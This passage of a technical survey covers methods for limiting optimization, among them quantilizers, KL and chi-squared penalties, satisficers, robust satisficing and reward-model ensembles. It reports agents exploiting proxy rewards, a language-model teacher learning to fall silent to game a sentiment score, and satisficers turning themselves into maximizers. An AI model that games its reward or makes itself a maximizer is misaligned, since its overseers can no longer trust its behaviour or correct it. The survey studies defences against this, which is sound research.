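|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base distribution) | 6.06 | 5.82 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 7.12 | 6.64 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 7.60 | 6.40 | 10% |
| 0.05 (always X) | 8.80 | 4.00 | 40% |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.5. As q falls further, the estimate keeps improving but the guarantee gets worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes quantilizers because lowering q seems to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly. Finding the best q requires a value for k, and a chooser who could see only the estimates would have no reason to stop at 0.5.

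The guarantee also assumes that the chooser doesn't know which options carry hidden harms. In the example, the evidence shows that only X is uncertain, so a chooser could pick Z and be sure of 7.2. The quantilizer's expected average welfare across both hypotheses is still 6.93, slightly above the 6.88 that the maximizer gets from X. Quantilizing partly makes up for using the wrong point estimate, but a maximizer that uses the mean does better.

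### Hidden benefits and unsafe base distributions

The bound can fail if some options are better than they look, because hidden benefits can offset hidden costs in the base distribution's average. Suppose S is worth 2 points more than its estimate and X is worth 20 points less. Under the base distribution, these errors cancel, since 0.5 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 never picks S and picks X twice as often as the base distribution does, so its choices are worth 2 points less than estimated on average.

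Carey works out what guarantee remains in such cases. If no hidden benefit exceeds b, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further b(1 − q)/q, which is the 2 points in this example. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs have a limit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or maximizing, depending on the numbers. A chooser can avoid the problem by limiting the average size of the errors, regardless of sign, because the original proof then applies to those sizes. In the example, that average is 2 rather than 0.

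A quantilizer can also cause harm when its base distribution is unsafe. Option Z is certain to leave group B with nothing, and the quantilizer doubles the probability of choosing Z from 0.15 to 0.3. The chance that group B ends up worse off than under the status quo also doubles, from 20% to 40%. Averaged over both hypotheses, group A's expected utility rises from 6.45 to 7.9 while group B's falls from 4.02 to 3.04. If earlier officials neglected a minority, a quantilizer that starts from their decisions will also choose options that neglect it, possibly more often. A quantilizer never picks an option with zero base probability, so removing Z from the base distribution would prevent this harm, but somebody would first have to recognize Z as unacceptable.

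The factor of 1/q also compounds over repeated decisions. With q = 0.5, a harmful sequence of ten choices can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Testing quantilizers on games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games whose proxy score differed from the true score. In Mountain Car, the aim was to drive out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, the aim was for a robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, while the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

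Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three games, for example by leaning forward and falling over in Hopper. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human games, and they beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true score every time. Compared with plain imitation of all the human games, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the theory's guarantees apply. This is weak evidence against the theory because the networks only approximated true quantilizers, but it suggests that good imitation can account for much of the benefit.

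A developer who can sample from the base distribution could build a quantilizer by drawing 100 options and picking at random from the best 10. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build one. Sampling requires many draws when q is small, since an option in the top millionth turns up about once in a million draws. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter site, a researcher on risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer directly is an open problem.

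### Best-of-n, KL and chi-squared penalties

In best-of-n sampling, an option can win only if it appears among the n draws from the base distribution, so its chance of winning is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same bound on hidden costs as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The benefit grows much more slowly with n than this bound does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that with normally distributed rewards, even perfect selection gains at most √(2 log n) standard deviations on average.

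A KL penalty of strength τ leads to the policy:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(U(x)/τ)

Here U(x) is the estimated value. The probability of an option rises exponentially with its estimate, so one option with a very high estimate can receive most of the probability. Limiting the KL divergence limits only the average logarithm of π(x)/π₀(x), which allows a few options to become vastly more likely. With a divergence of 2, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution can rise to 18%. A quantilizer with the same maximum divergence has q = e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million.

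The effect is weaker if the score is an option's rank within the base distribution. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that with rank-based rewards, a KL penalty of 0.01 makes only the top 5% of responses more likely, and a penalty of 0.001 only the top 1%. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the formula above implies that a penalty of τ makes no response more than about 1/τ times as likely, or 100 times for a penalty of 0.01. The result resembles a quantilizer with a soft cutoff.

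Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. It limits the average of the ratio itself, which they call the coverage coefficient:

C = E_π[π(x)/π₀(x)]

Under this penalty, an option's probability rises in a straight line with its estimate instead of exponentially. If e(x) is the error in the estimate, positive or negative, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives:

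|E_π[e]| ≤ √(C × E_π₀[e²])

This suits reward models because developers can measure the mean squared error on responses from the base distribution. A similar inequality for KL, E_π[c] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(c)], is useful only when the average of exp(c) under π₀ is small. With heavy-tailed errors that average is infinite, so the inequality doesn't limit the expected error.

| Method | What it limits | What must be small under the base distribution |
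|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | π(x)/π₀(x) ≤ 1/q for every option | Average hidden cost, if costs are non-negative |
| Best-of-n | π(x)/π₀(x) ≤ n for every option | Average hidden cost, if costs are non-negative |
| Chi-squared penalty | Average of π(x)/π₀(x) | Mean squared error |
| KL penalty | Average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) | Average of exp(hidden cost) |

In the table below for the four-option example, the KL penalty is set to give a divergence of 0.69, and the chi-squared penalty is set to give a coverage coefficient of 2. These values match those of the quantilizer with q = 0.5.

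| Method | Chance of X | Chance that group B gets −20 | Estimated average welfare | True average if hypothesis 2 holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 10% | 4% | 6.65 | 6.18 |
| Quantilizer | 10% | 4% | 7.12 | 6.64 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 17% | 7% | 7.20 | 6.38 |
| KL penalty | 37% | 15% | 7.47 | 5.70 |

Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared penalty in a method that changes one line of direct preference optimization. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs to match any given policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. Methods without such caution may need data that covers every policy they could choose, because overrating a single response can lead to a bad choice. The proof assumes that all answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single reward function. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have this guarantee for general preferences,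 which may not fit any single reward function. Disagreement between groups can easily produce such preferences. Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns the pooled reward, so a policy could meet it and still serve a minority badly.

### When the base distribution is an imitation

The base distribution may come from a model trained to imitate trusted people. Good training makes KL(trusted ‖ imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(policy ‖ trusted), which can still be huge. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is then only about 0.01. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite.

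Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem about ideal imitators and simple, unprecedented events as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the imitated people behave. Construct a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then switches to a high-scoring policy.
2. Before the event, the data can't distinguish the two hypotheses.
3. The second hypothesis needs a slightly longer computer program, so the imitator considers it less likely, but only by a factor of 2 for each extra bit.
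4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the high-scoring policy a share of its probability that depends only on the number of extra bits. An optimizer can switch to that policy for a KL cost of about 0.7 per bit.

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a copy of Mixtral 8x7B played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by another model. The KL divergence over the whole conversation was limited to 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty replies earned a neutral reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because the base model also predicted more silence once the conversation had fallen silent. With a limit of 10, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged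 the unmodified teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the teacher trained under the limit of 10, and in 89% with the one trained under the limit of 20.

When the total divergence limit was 10, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and when the limit was 20, it was more frequent in the longer ones. A small average divergence per word is therefore poor evidence that behavior has barely changed.

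A divergence of 10 is enough to make a behavior certain even if the base model shows it in only one of 22,026 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the behavior appears in even one of 22,000 real conversations. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make it at most ten times as frequent as in the base model, so it would remain rare. With q below 1/22,026, the quantilizer could choose it every time.

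Cohen and colleagues show that limiting the total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from some options to others, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, only the highest-scoring actions become more likely, even if the base policy perfectly copies the trusted people.

The proposed remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is among them, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the trusted people, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for large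 models.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

A satisficer that accepts any plan above a threshold has no base distribution to keep it near familiar behavior. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that such an agent may turn itself into a maximizer. If any available plan reaches the threshold of expected utility, a maximizer's plan does too. Writing a maximizer may be easier than working out a detailed plan, and the satisficer's rule doesn't forbid it.

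A reader's comment describes a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round, where the host offers 9 and then, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expectation to 9. Other readers replied that an agent that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9.

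The title overstates the argument, since a satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, although it loses nothing either. Threshold satisficing across hypotheses does rule out some maximizers. In the four-option example with a threshold of 6, it rules out handing the decision to a maximizer that picks X, because X meets the threshold only under hypothesis 1. But it allows a maximizer that picks Z, which meets the threshold under both hypotheses, and it doesn't limit side effects that the welfare estimate leaves out.

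MIRI's summary argues that quantilizers can avoid this problem because building a maximizer is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives building a maximizer a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. This reply is weaker if the base distribution imitates AI developers, who routinely build optimizers.

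In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong later considered an agent that must keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. A pure maximizer would usually overshoot this range, but the agent could still combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. For example, a 90% chance of a utility of 1 and a 10% chance of 0 gives an expected utility of 0.9, which is within a range of 0.8 to 1.

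### Aspirations instead of objectives

SatisfIA, a research project by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, develops agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number, called the aspiration. The agent can do this if its model of the world is correct and the aspiration lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any plan can achieve.

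One way to hit the target is to choose at random between the plan with the highest total and the plan with the lowest, with suitable probabilities. Heitzig and colleagues give an example of why this would be catastrophic. An agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm instead works step by step:

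1. For each available action, calculate the range of expected totals that remain achievable after it.
2. Give each action its own aspiration within that range, and pick one action whose aspiration is at or below the current target and one whose aspiration is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average aspiration equal the target.
4. After seeing the result, rescale the aspiration to the range that is now achievable, and repeat.

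For instance, an agent that wants four apples might go to a market that sells packs of three. It buys one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3, which gives four apples on average. Working step by step also avoids comparing every complete plan. A quantilizer over whole plans would have to compare them all, and their number grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent might face.

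Many plans can meet the same aspiration, and Heitzig and colleagues want to choose safer ones, for instance those that change the environment less. The choice can matter a lot. In the four-option example, suppose the aspiration is an average welfare of 7 under the most likely hypothesis. Both a coin flip between Y and Z and a lottery that picks X with a probability of about 53% and S otherwise would meet it. The coin flip never gives group B less than 0, but the lottery has a 21% chance of giving it −20.

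*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to several criteria without combining them into a single score. The aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations. For example, a planner could require an expected utility of at least 6.5 for group A and at least 5 for group B. Among the four options, only Y meets both conditions. But because the conditions apply to expected values, a lottery that picks Y five times out of six and Z otherwise would also pass, even though it would leave group B with nothing one time in six.

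The project assumes that people write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the learned model of the world. This excludes systems, such as current language models, in which a single neural network does both jobs. The guarantee also depends on the world model being right, so a wrong estimate of what group B wants would carry over into the plan.

### What limited optimization costs

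In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind argues that satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to be worthwhile because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. It adds that researchers have not tested most methods for limiting optimization in frontier systems. The main exception it gives is myopic training with approval feedback, which limits how far ahead the agent optimizes and rewards it for steps that an overseer considers sensible.

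The objection is strongest for tasks where good options are extremely rare under the base distribution. If only one human-like attempt in a billion would solve a problem, a quantilizer needs a q of around one in a billion to solve it reliably. Its bound then provides almost no guarantee, because it allows a billion times the base distribution's hidden harm.

For many other decisions, such as setting a town's library hours, there is little need for a one-in-a-billion option because mild optimization gets most of the benefit. If estimated values are normally distributed under the base distribution, the top 10% of options average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67 and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Going from the top 10% to the top 0.1% therefore less than doubles the estimated gain, but makes the limit on hidden harm 100 times higher. Part of that extra gain may also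 be illusory because of the optimizer's curse.

Taylor also proposed "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a specified domain. An agent could optimize freely elsewhere, provided somebody has correctly identified where the dangerous side effects would occur. Developers already accept some loss of estimated reward when they use a KL penalty. A fair test would compare the methods at the same level of true performance and measure the harm each one causes. Carey's games come closest to this, but they are far simpler than the work frontier systems do.

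## Distributionally robust optimization and robust satisficing

A chooser who can describe how an estimate is likely to be wrong can build those errors into the objective, whereas a quantilizer needs no such description. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) ranks options by their worst expected result over a set of plausible probability distributions. In robust satisficing, the chooser sets a target and picks the option whose expected result falls below it most slowly as the true distribution departs from the estimate. Operations researchers developed both for problems such as investing and stocking warehouses, and AI researchers have since applied DRO to reward models.

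### A radius or a target

Let P̂ be the estimated distribution over hypotheses, and let d(P, P̂) be the distance from it to some other distribution P. In DRO the user sets a radius r and chooses the option x with the highest value of:

min E_P[W(x)], over all P with d(P, P̂) ≤ r

A common measure of distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. If any two different hypotheses are one unit apart, it equals the total variation distance, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes. In the four-option example, that is how far the probability of hypothesis 2 is from its estimated value of 0.4.

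The worst case for X is the highest probability of hypothesis 2 that the radius r allows, which gives X an expected average welfare of 6.88 − 4.8r. The other three options have the same average welfare under both hypotheses, so their worst cases are 7.2 for Z, 6.8 for Y and 5.0 for S at every radius. Z's worst case is always the highest. Y's is better than X's above a radius of 0.08/4.8 = 1/60, where the probability of hypothesis 2 can reach about 0.417. At a radius of 0.6, that probability can reach 1, and X's worst case is 4.0.

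Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, proposed the alternative. The user sets a target τ and looks for the option that satisfies the following condition with the smallest k:

E_P[W(x)] ≥ τ − k × d(P, P̂), for every distribution P

They call k the fragility. An option with a fragility of 2 can fall at most 0.2 points below the target if the estimate is off by 0.1, and at most 1 point if it is off by 0.5. The condition applies to every distribution, but it allows a larger shortfall under those further from the estimate.

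With a target of 6.5, the most demanding case for X is the one where hypothesis 2 is certain. This case is 0.6 away from the estimate and leaves X 2.5 points short, so X needs a k of 2.5/0.6, or about 4.17. Y and Z never fall below 6.5, so they need a k of 0. S misses the target even if the estimate is exactly right, so no k is large enough.

| Target | k for X | k for Z | k for Y | k for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
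| 5 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 4.17 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 6.85 | 4.75 | 0 | None | None |
| 7 | None | 0 | None | None |
| 8 | None | None | None | None |

At a target of 8, threshold satisficing selects X despite the risk, but the robust satisficing model has no solution, from which the user can infer that the target is too ambitious for the evidence. The size of a shortfall also matters in this model, so X would miss every target in the table if its average welfare under hypothesis 2 were −50 instead of 4.

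Neither model would prefer Y to Z, because Z has the higher average welfare under both hypotheses. (Applying the worst case to groups of people instead of hypotheses leads to a different method, worst-group training.)

### Choosing the number

A radius is hard to defend because it measures distance in an abstract space of distributions, which *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) observes is difficult to translate into real-world terms. Someone who sets a radius of 0.1 in the example has to explain why hypothesis 2 might have a probability of 0.5 but not 0.51. A target is at least in the same units as the outcome. Residents can argue about whether an average welfare of 6.5 is acceptable, and a target of 5.0 clearly requires an option that is no worse on average than the status quo.

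Long and colleagues suggest setting the target by deciding how much estimated performance to give up. If the best option has an estimated cost of 100, a tolerance of 5% means a target of 105. With welfare, the size of a percentage sacrifice depends on where the utility scale puts its zero, and there is often no natural place for it. Giving up 10% of Z's 7.2 points means losing 0.72 points, which leaves a target of 6.48. If 100 were added to everyone's utility, the same 10% would be almost 11 points. A planner could avoid this by stating the sacrifice in points, or as a share of the improvement over the status quo.

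The target still has to reflect how unreliable the estimate is. With a target of 5, Z, Y and S all have a fragility of 0, and the model gives no reason to choose among them. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, propose a formula that ties the sacrifice to the amount of data:

τ = Ẑ − χσ̂/√N

The target is Ẑ − χσ̂/√N, where Ẑ is the highest average reward that any option achieves on N past observations, σ̂ is the standard deviation of that option's reward, and χ is a number the user picks to express caution. With a standard deviation of 3 and χ = 1, the target is 0.3 points below the best estimate after 100 observations and 0.03 below it after 10,000. The user must then choose χ, which is not much easier to justify than the radius of an ambiguity set.

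This formula needs repeated observations, as does any rule that sets the radius by sample size. An investor has years of past returns, and their distribution approaches the true one as the record gets longer. The 0.4 in the four-option example is a degree of belief about a single fact. There are no past cases from which to estimate it, and the "true distribution" assigns probability 1 to whichever hypothesis is true. A planner could still use either model to see how much a decision depends on a doubtful probability, but the statistical guarantees below wouldn't apply. They would apply more naturally to a random survey of residents, where each answer is an observation.

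### When the two models agree

Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, proved that the two models have the same family of solutions under certain conditions. Both models have to use the Wasserstein distance. The chooser has to be able to mix decisions, as an investor can by splitting money between two funds, and a mixture of two decisions has to produce at least as much welfare as the average of the two.

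The proof in Wang, Ran and colleagues rests on a way of rewriting DRO. Let k*(τ) be the smallest fragility with which any option can meet the target τ. For a radius r, DRO is then equivalent to choosing the target with the highest value of:

τ − r × k*(τ)

The radius sets how much a user will relax the target to reduce fragility by one unit. Given a radius, the user can find the best target under that trade-off, and robust satisficing with that target gives the same decision. A user who starts with a target instead can find the matching radius from the slope of k*(τ).

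Suppose Z is unavailable and the planner may use lotteries. At a target of 6.8, Y has a fragility of 0. At 6.88, only X meets the target, with a fragility of 4.8. At 6.84, the planner chooses an even lottery between X and Y, with a fragility of 2.4. Fragility therefore rises by 60 for each extra point of the target. The matching radius is 1/60, where DRO switches from X to Y. At that radius DRO is indifferent among all lotteries between X and Y, so the target gives the user finer control than the radius does.

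The equivalence can fail when the choice is from a fixed menu without lotteries, as many public choices are. For example, the menu might also include a cautious version of X, with an average welfare of 8.03 under hypothesis 1 and 5.03 under hypothesis 2. Its worst case at radius r is 6.83 − 3r, and at every radius either X or Y has a higher one, so DRO never picks it. With a target of 6.82, Y falls short, and robust satisficing picks the cautious version because its fragility is about 2.98, compared with 4.7 for X. Wang, Ran and colleagues give a similar example with three yes-or-no decisions, in which one solution appears only under robust satisficing.

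*From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) makes a related link in pricing. It studies a monopolist who has only an estimate of what buyers will pay, and uses the steady relationship between the radius and worst-case revenue to turn one model into the other.

Wang, Ran and colleagues found that even where the equivalence holds, the models can perform differently in practice, depending on how users select the radius or target. For example, trying ten evenly spaced radii will usually test different solutions than trying ten evenly spaced targets. Because of the equivalence, a guarantee proved for one model still carries over to the other.

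### Guarantees and experiments

The basic guarantee of robust satisficing follows from its definition. If an option meets the target τ with fragility k, then for any distance r, the chance that its true expected reward falls below τ − kr is at most the chance that the true distribution is more than r away from the estimate. A single solution therefore comes with a guarantee at every distance, while DRO's guarantee covers only the radius the user chose.

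Li and colleagues derive further results for problems in which the aim is to keep an expected loss low. They assume that the data are light-tailed and that the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data. Let J* be the lowest loss anyone could achieve by knowing the true distribution, and let ε be the tolerance, so that the target is 1 + ε times the best loss on the sample. With high probability, the excess loss is at most:

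εJ* + (2 + ε) × L × r_N

r_N bounds the likely distance between a sample of N observations and the true distribution. If the decision is applied to a different population, the bound grows by (2 + ε)L times the distance between the populations. Covering the same change with DRO would require enlarging the radius until the set included the new population, which makes the worst case more severe.

The bound is loose when the data have many dimensions. For m-dimensional data with m above 2, r_N shrinks like N^(−1/m), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many observations. Sim and colleagues cite a newer DRO result whose rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and show that robust satisficing can use it too.

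Long and colleagues tested the model on an investment portfolio and on network lot-sizing, which involves deciding how much stock to keep at each location. They found that it was more effective at improving performance on new data by several measures, which eases the optimizer's curse. Sim and colleagues used real data on wine investments and on the pricing of several products. Their version earned higher expected rewards at lower risk than a standard approach that predicts outcomes and then optimizes as if the predictions were right. The advantage was largest when data were scarce, which is common. They cite a rule of thumb that predicting ten quantities from two pieces of side information requires at least 1,090 observations, or more than 20 years of weekly records.

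Li and colleagues used simulated data to compare how sensitive DRO and robust satisficing are to their settings. They fitted a linear model to data from one population and measured its squared error on another in which the true coefficients were 10% smaller. The two methods did about equally well at their best settings, which were a radius of about 0.215 for DRO and a target of about 1.285 times the lowest loss on the sample for robust satisficing. When the settings were off by up to 15%, the error rose as high as 0.30 with DRO but only to 0.125 with robust satisficing. This supports the claim that a target is easier to set, although a 15% mistake in the radius is not obviously the same size as a 15% mistake in the target. Both methods can reach the same solutions in this problem, so the difference comes entirely from the scale on which the user searches for them.

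### Taking the lowest of several reward models

Developers who train a language model on human feedback can apply the worst-case idea by training several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores for a response:

- The mean of the scores, which isn't cautious, because one model that badly overrates a response can still raise the mean enough for training to exploit it.
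- The lowest score, which prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes responses on which the models disagree.

Taking the lowest score for each response separately is more pessimistic than DRO over the same reward models. Suppose one model gives two responses scores of 3 and 1, and a second model gives them 1 and 3. A policy that uses each response half the time has an expected score of 2 under either model, so DRO also scores it 2. But the lowest score for each response is 1, so taking those scores first gives the policy only 1.

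Taking the minimum score also helps only if the models make different errors. In the four-option example, unlimited pairwise comparisons put X first even if hypothesis 2 is true. Ten reward models trained on those comparisons would therefore all make the same error, and X would still have the highest minimum score.

Another obstacle is that an ensemble of large reward models takes extra memory and computing time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looks for a measure of uncertainty that developers can add to a single, already-trained model.

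### One formula for uncertainty corrections

The three ways of combining scores turn out to be versions of a single rule. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution p over the reward of each response. They imagine an adversary that can replace p with any distribution Q, but pays a price of β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The worst result for the developer is:

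−β log E_p[exp(−reward/β)]

This "effective reward" replaces the usual score. When β is very large, the penalty for changing p keeps the adversary from changing it, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, that penalty disappears, and the formula gives the lowest possible reward. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus a term proportional to the variance.

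Applied to the average welfare of X, whose mean is 6.88 and variance 5.53, the formula gives:

| β | Effective value of X | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6.88 | 6.88 |
| 5 | 6.31 | 6.33 |
| 1 | 4.90 | 4.12 |
| 0.5 | 4.46 | 1.35 |
| Near 0 | 4.00 | Falls without limit |

The variance penalty is accurate for mild caution, but at β = 0.5 it puts X at 1.35, far below the 4.0 that X achieves under the worse of the two hypotheses. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem with an imagined ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which rate a response highly while two rate it poorly. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few models provide too little information about the rest of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

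The formula helps explain why the minimum, which discards every score but one, sometimes does worse than the mean in experiments with small ensembles or very similar models. The paper contains no experiments. To avoid choosing another number, it sets β equal to the strength of the KL penalty that developers already use, but the two control different things, and Hahami and colleagues say they need not match. Their correction also depends on p being a fair measure of ignorance. If the spread in p comes from disagreement among people, the formula will penalize options that divide opinion, even when their average value is certain.

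Another way to use the same information is to trust uncertain scores less instead of lowering them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a concise answer 8 but wrongly gives 20 to a long one full of buzzwords, which raises the average of the four responses to 9. After GRPO rescales the scores, the concise answer gets −0.15 and the long one +1.66, so training discourages the better answer.

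Pan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range for each score and give less weight to responses with wide ranges. They report better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. They also prove that the ranges contain the true reward at the stated rate if new responses resemble the calibration responses. Optimization tends to break that condition because it steers the language model toward unusual responses.

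### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

DRO can be so cautious that it ignores useful information. In the four-option example without Z, X has slightly higher expected welfare than Y, but DRO rejects X as soon as the probability of hypothesis 2 might be 0.417 instead of 0.4. It gives no weight to the equally plausible possibility that the probability is below 0.4, in which case choosing Y would be the mistake.

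In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) respond by minimizing worst-case regret, where regret is measured against the best policy for the same plausible reward function. With a radius of 0.1 in the example, X could turn out 0.40 points worse than Y, and Y could turn out 0.56 points worse than X. X therefore has the lower worst-case regret, until the radius reaches about 0.43. If the choice can be randomized, the best option at a radius of 0.1 is to pick X 58% of the time and Y otherwise, which limits the worst-case expected regret to 0.23.

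The regret-based rule is less pessimistic, but that isn't always an improvement. In this case, it still selects the option that might give group B −20.

For language models, Wang, Liu and Blanchet let an adversary change the rewards of the possible responses to a prompt by a total of at most δ. If r̂ᵢ is the estimated reward of response i and πᵢ is its probability, the two approaches maximize:

DRO: Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ × max πᵢ

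Regret: Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − max(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)

The DRO penalty depends on the probability of the most likely response, but not on which response that is. The regret version penalizes giving a low probability to a response with a high estimated reward, because that response might be the best. For three responses with estimated rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2, DRO splits the probability evenly between the first two, while minimizing regret gives the first 75% and the second 25%.

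Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the estimated rewards rank the responses correctly, the regret-based policy has a true reward at least as high as that of the DRO policy. This condition is demanding here, because overoptimization is most harmful when the top-ranked response is actually bad. If the first response in the example were truly worth 0 and the second 2, the even split would be worth 1 and the regret-based policy only 0.5.

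To train a language model this way, they add a bonus to the reward in GRPO, which takes little extra computation. The bonus uses a handful of sampled responses to approximate the adversary's choice, and δ grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model becomes less reliable with distance. The test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. One reward model served as the proxy, and a larger one, which agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs, supplied the gold score. The table gives the highest average gain in gold score during training, over five runs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older standard training method.

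| Method | Peak gain in gold score | Proxy gain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with sampled bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

DRO and both ensembles did worse than training with no protection. But DRO's low score reflects the choice of radius as much as the method. With δ set to zero, DRO is the same as ordinary GRPO, so a better-chosen radius should have brought it close to 1.27. Wang, Liu and Blanchet gave DRO and the regret method the same information about δ, which makes the comparison fair for one budget but doesn't show how each method performs at its best. The simpler regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, also did worse than GRPO, so the gain depended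 on the refinements as well as on regret.

They tuned their method's settings with the gold model, but real developers would need human judgments for that. Their theory begins with a population of users who want different things, but only the users' mean reward for each response affects the result. The method therefore guards against a wrong estimate of the average, not against harm to a minority.

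### Guarding against every correlated reward

Setting a radius in terms of reward errors requires some idea of how large those errors are. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead uses a more familiar number, the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward. It measures ρ on the behavior of a trusted reference policy and trains the agent to do well under every reward function that has that correlation with the proxy.

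A proxy can correlate with true welfare and still lead to large failures. In the quantilizer example, the base distribution gives S, Y, Z and X probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose the proxy is average welfare under hypothesis 1, but hypothesis 2 is true. X is then the best option on the proxy and the worst in truth, yet the correlation is about 0.54 because the base distribution gives X so little weight.

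Liu and colleagues work out the worst case exactly. Let R be the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy π₀. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, a policy π improves on the reference policy by at least:

ρE_π[R] − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − E_π[R]²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, and it equals the coverage coefficient minus 1. The first term is the improvement that the correlation predicts. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy in ways that the proxy doesn't account for.

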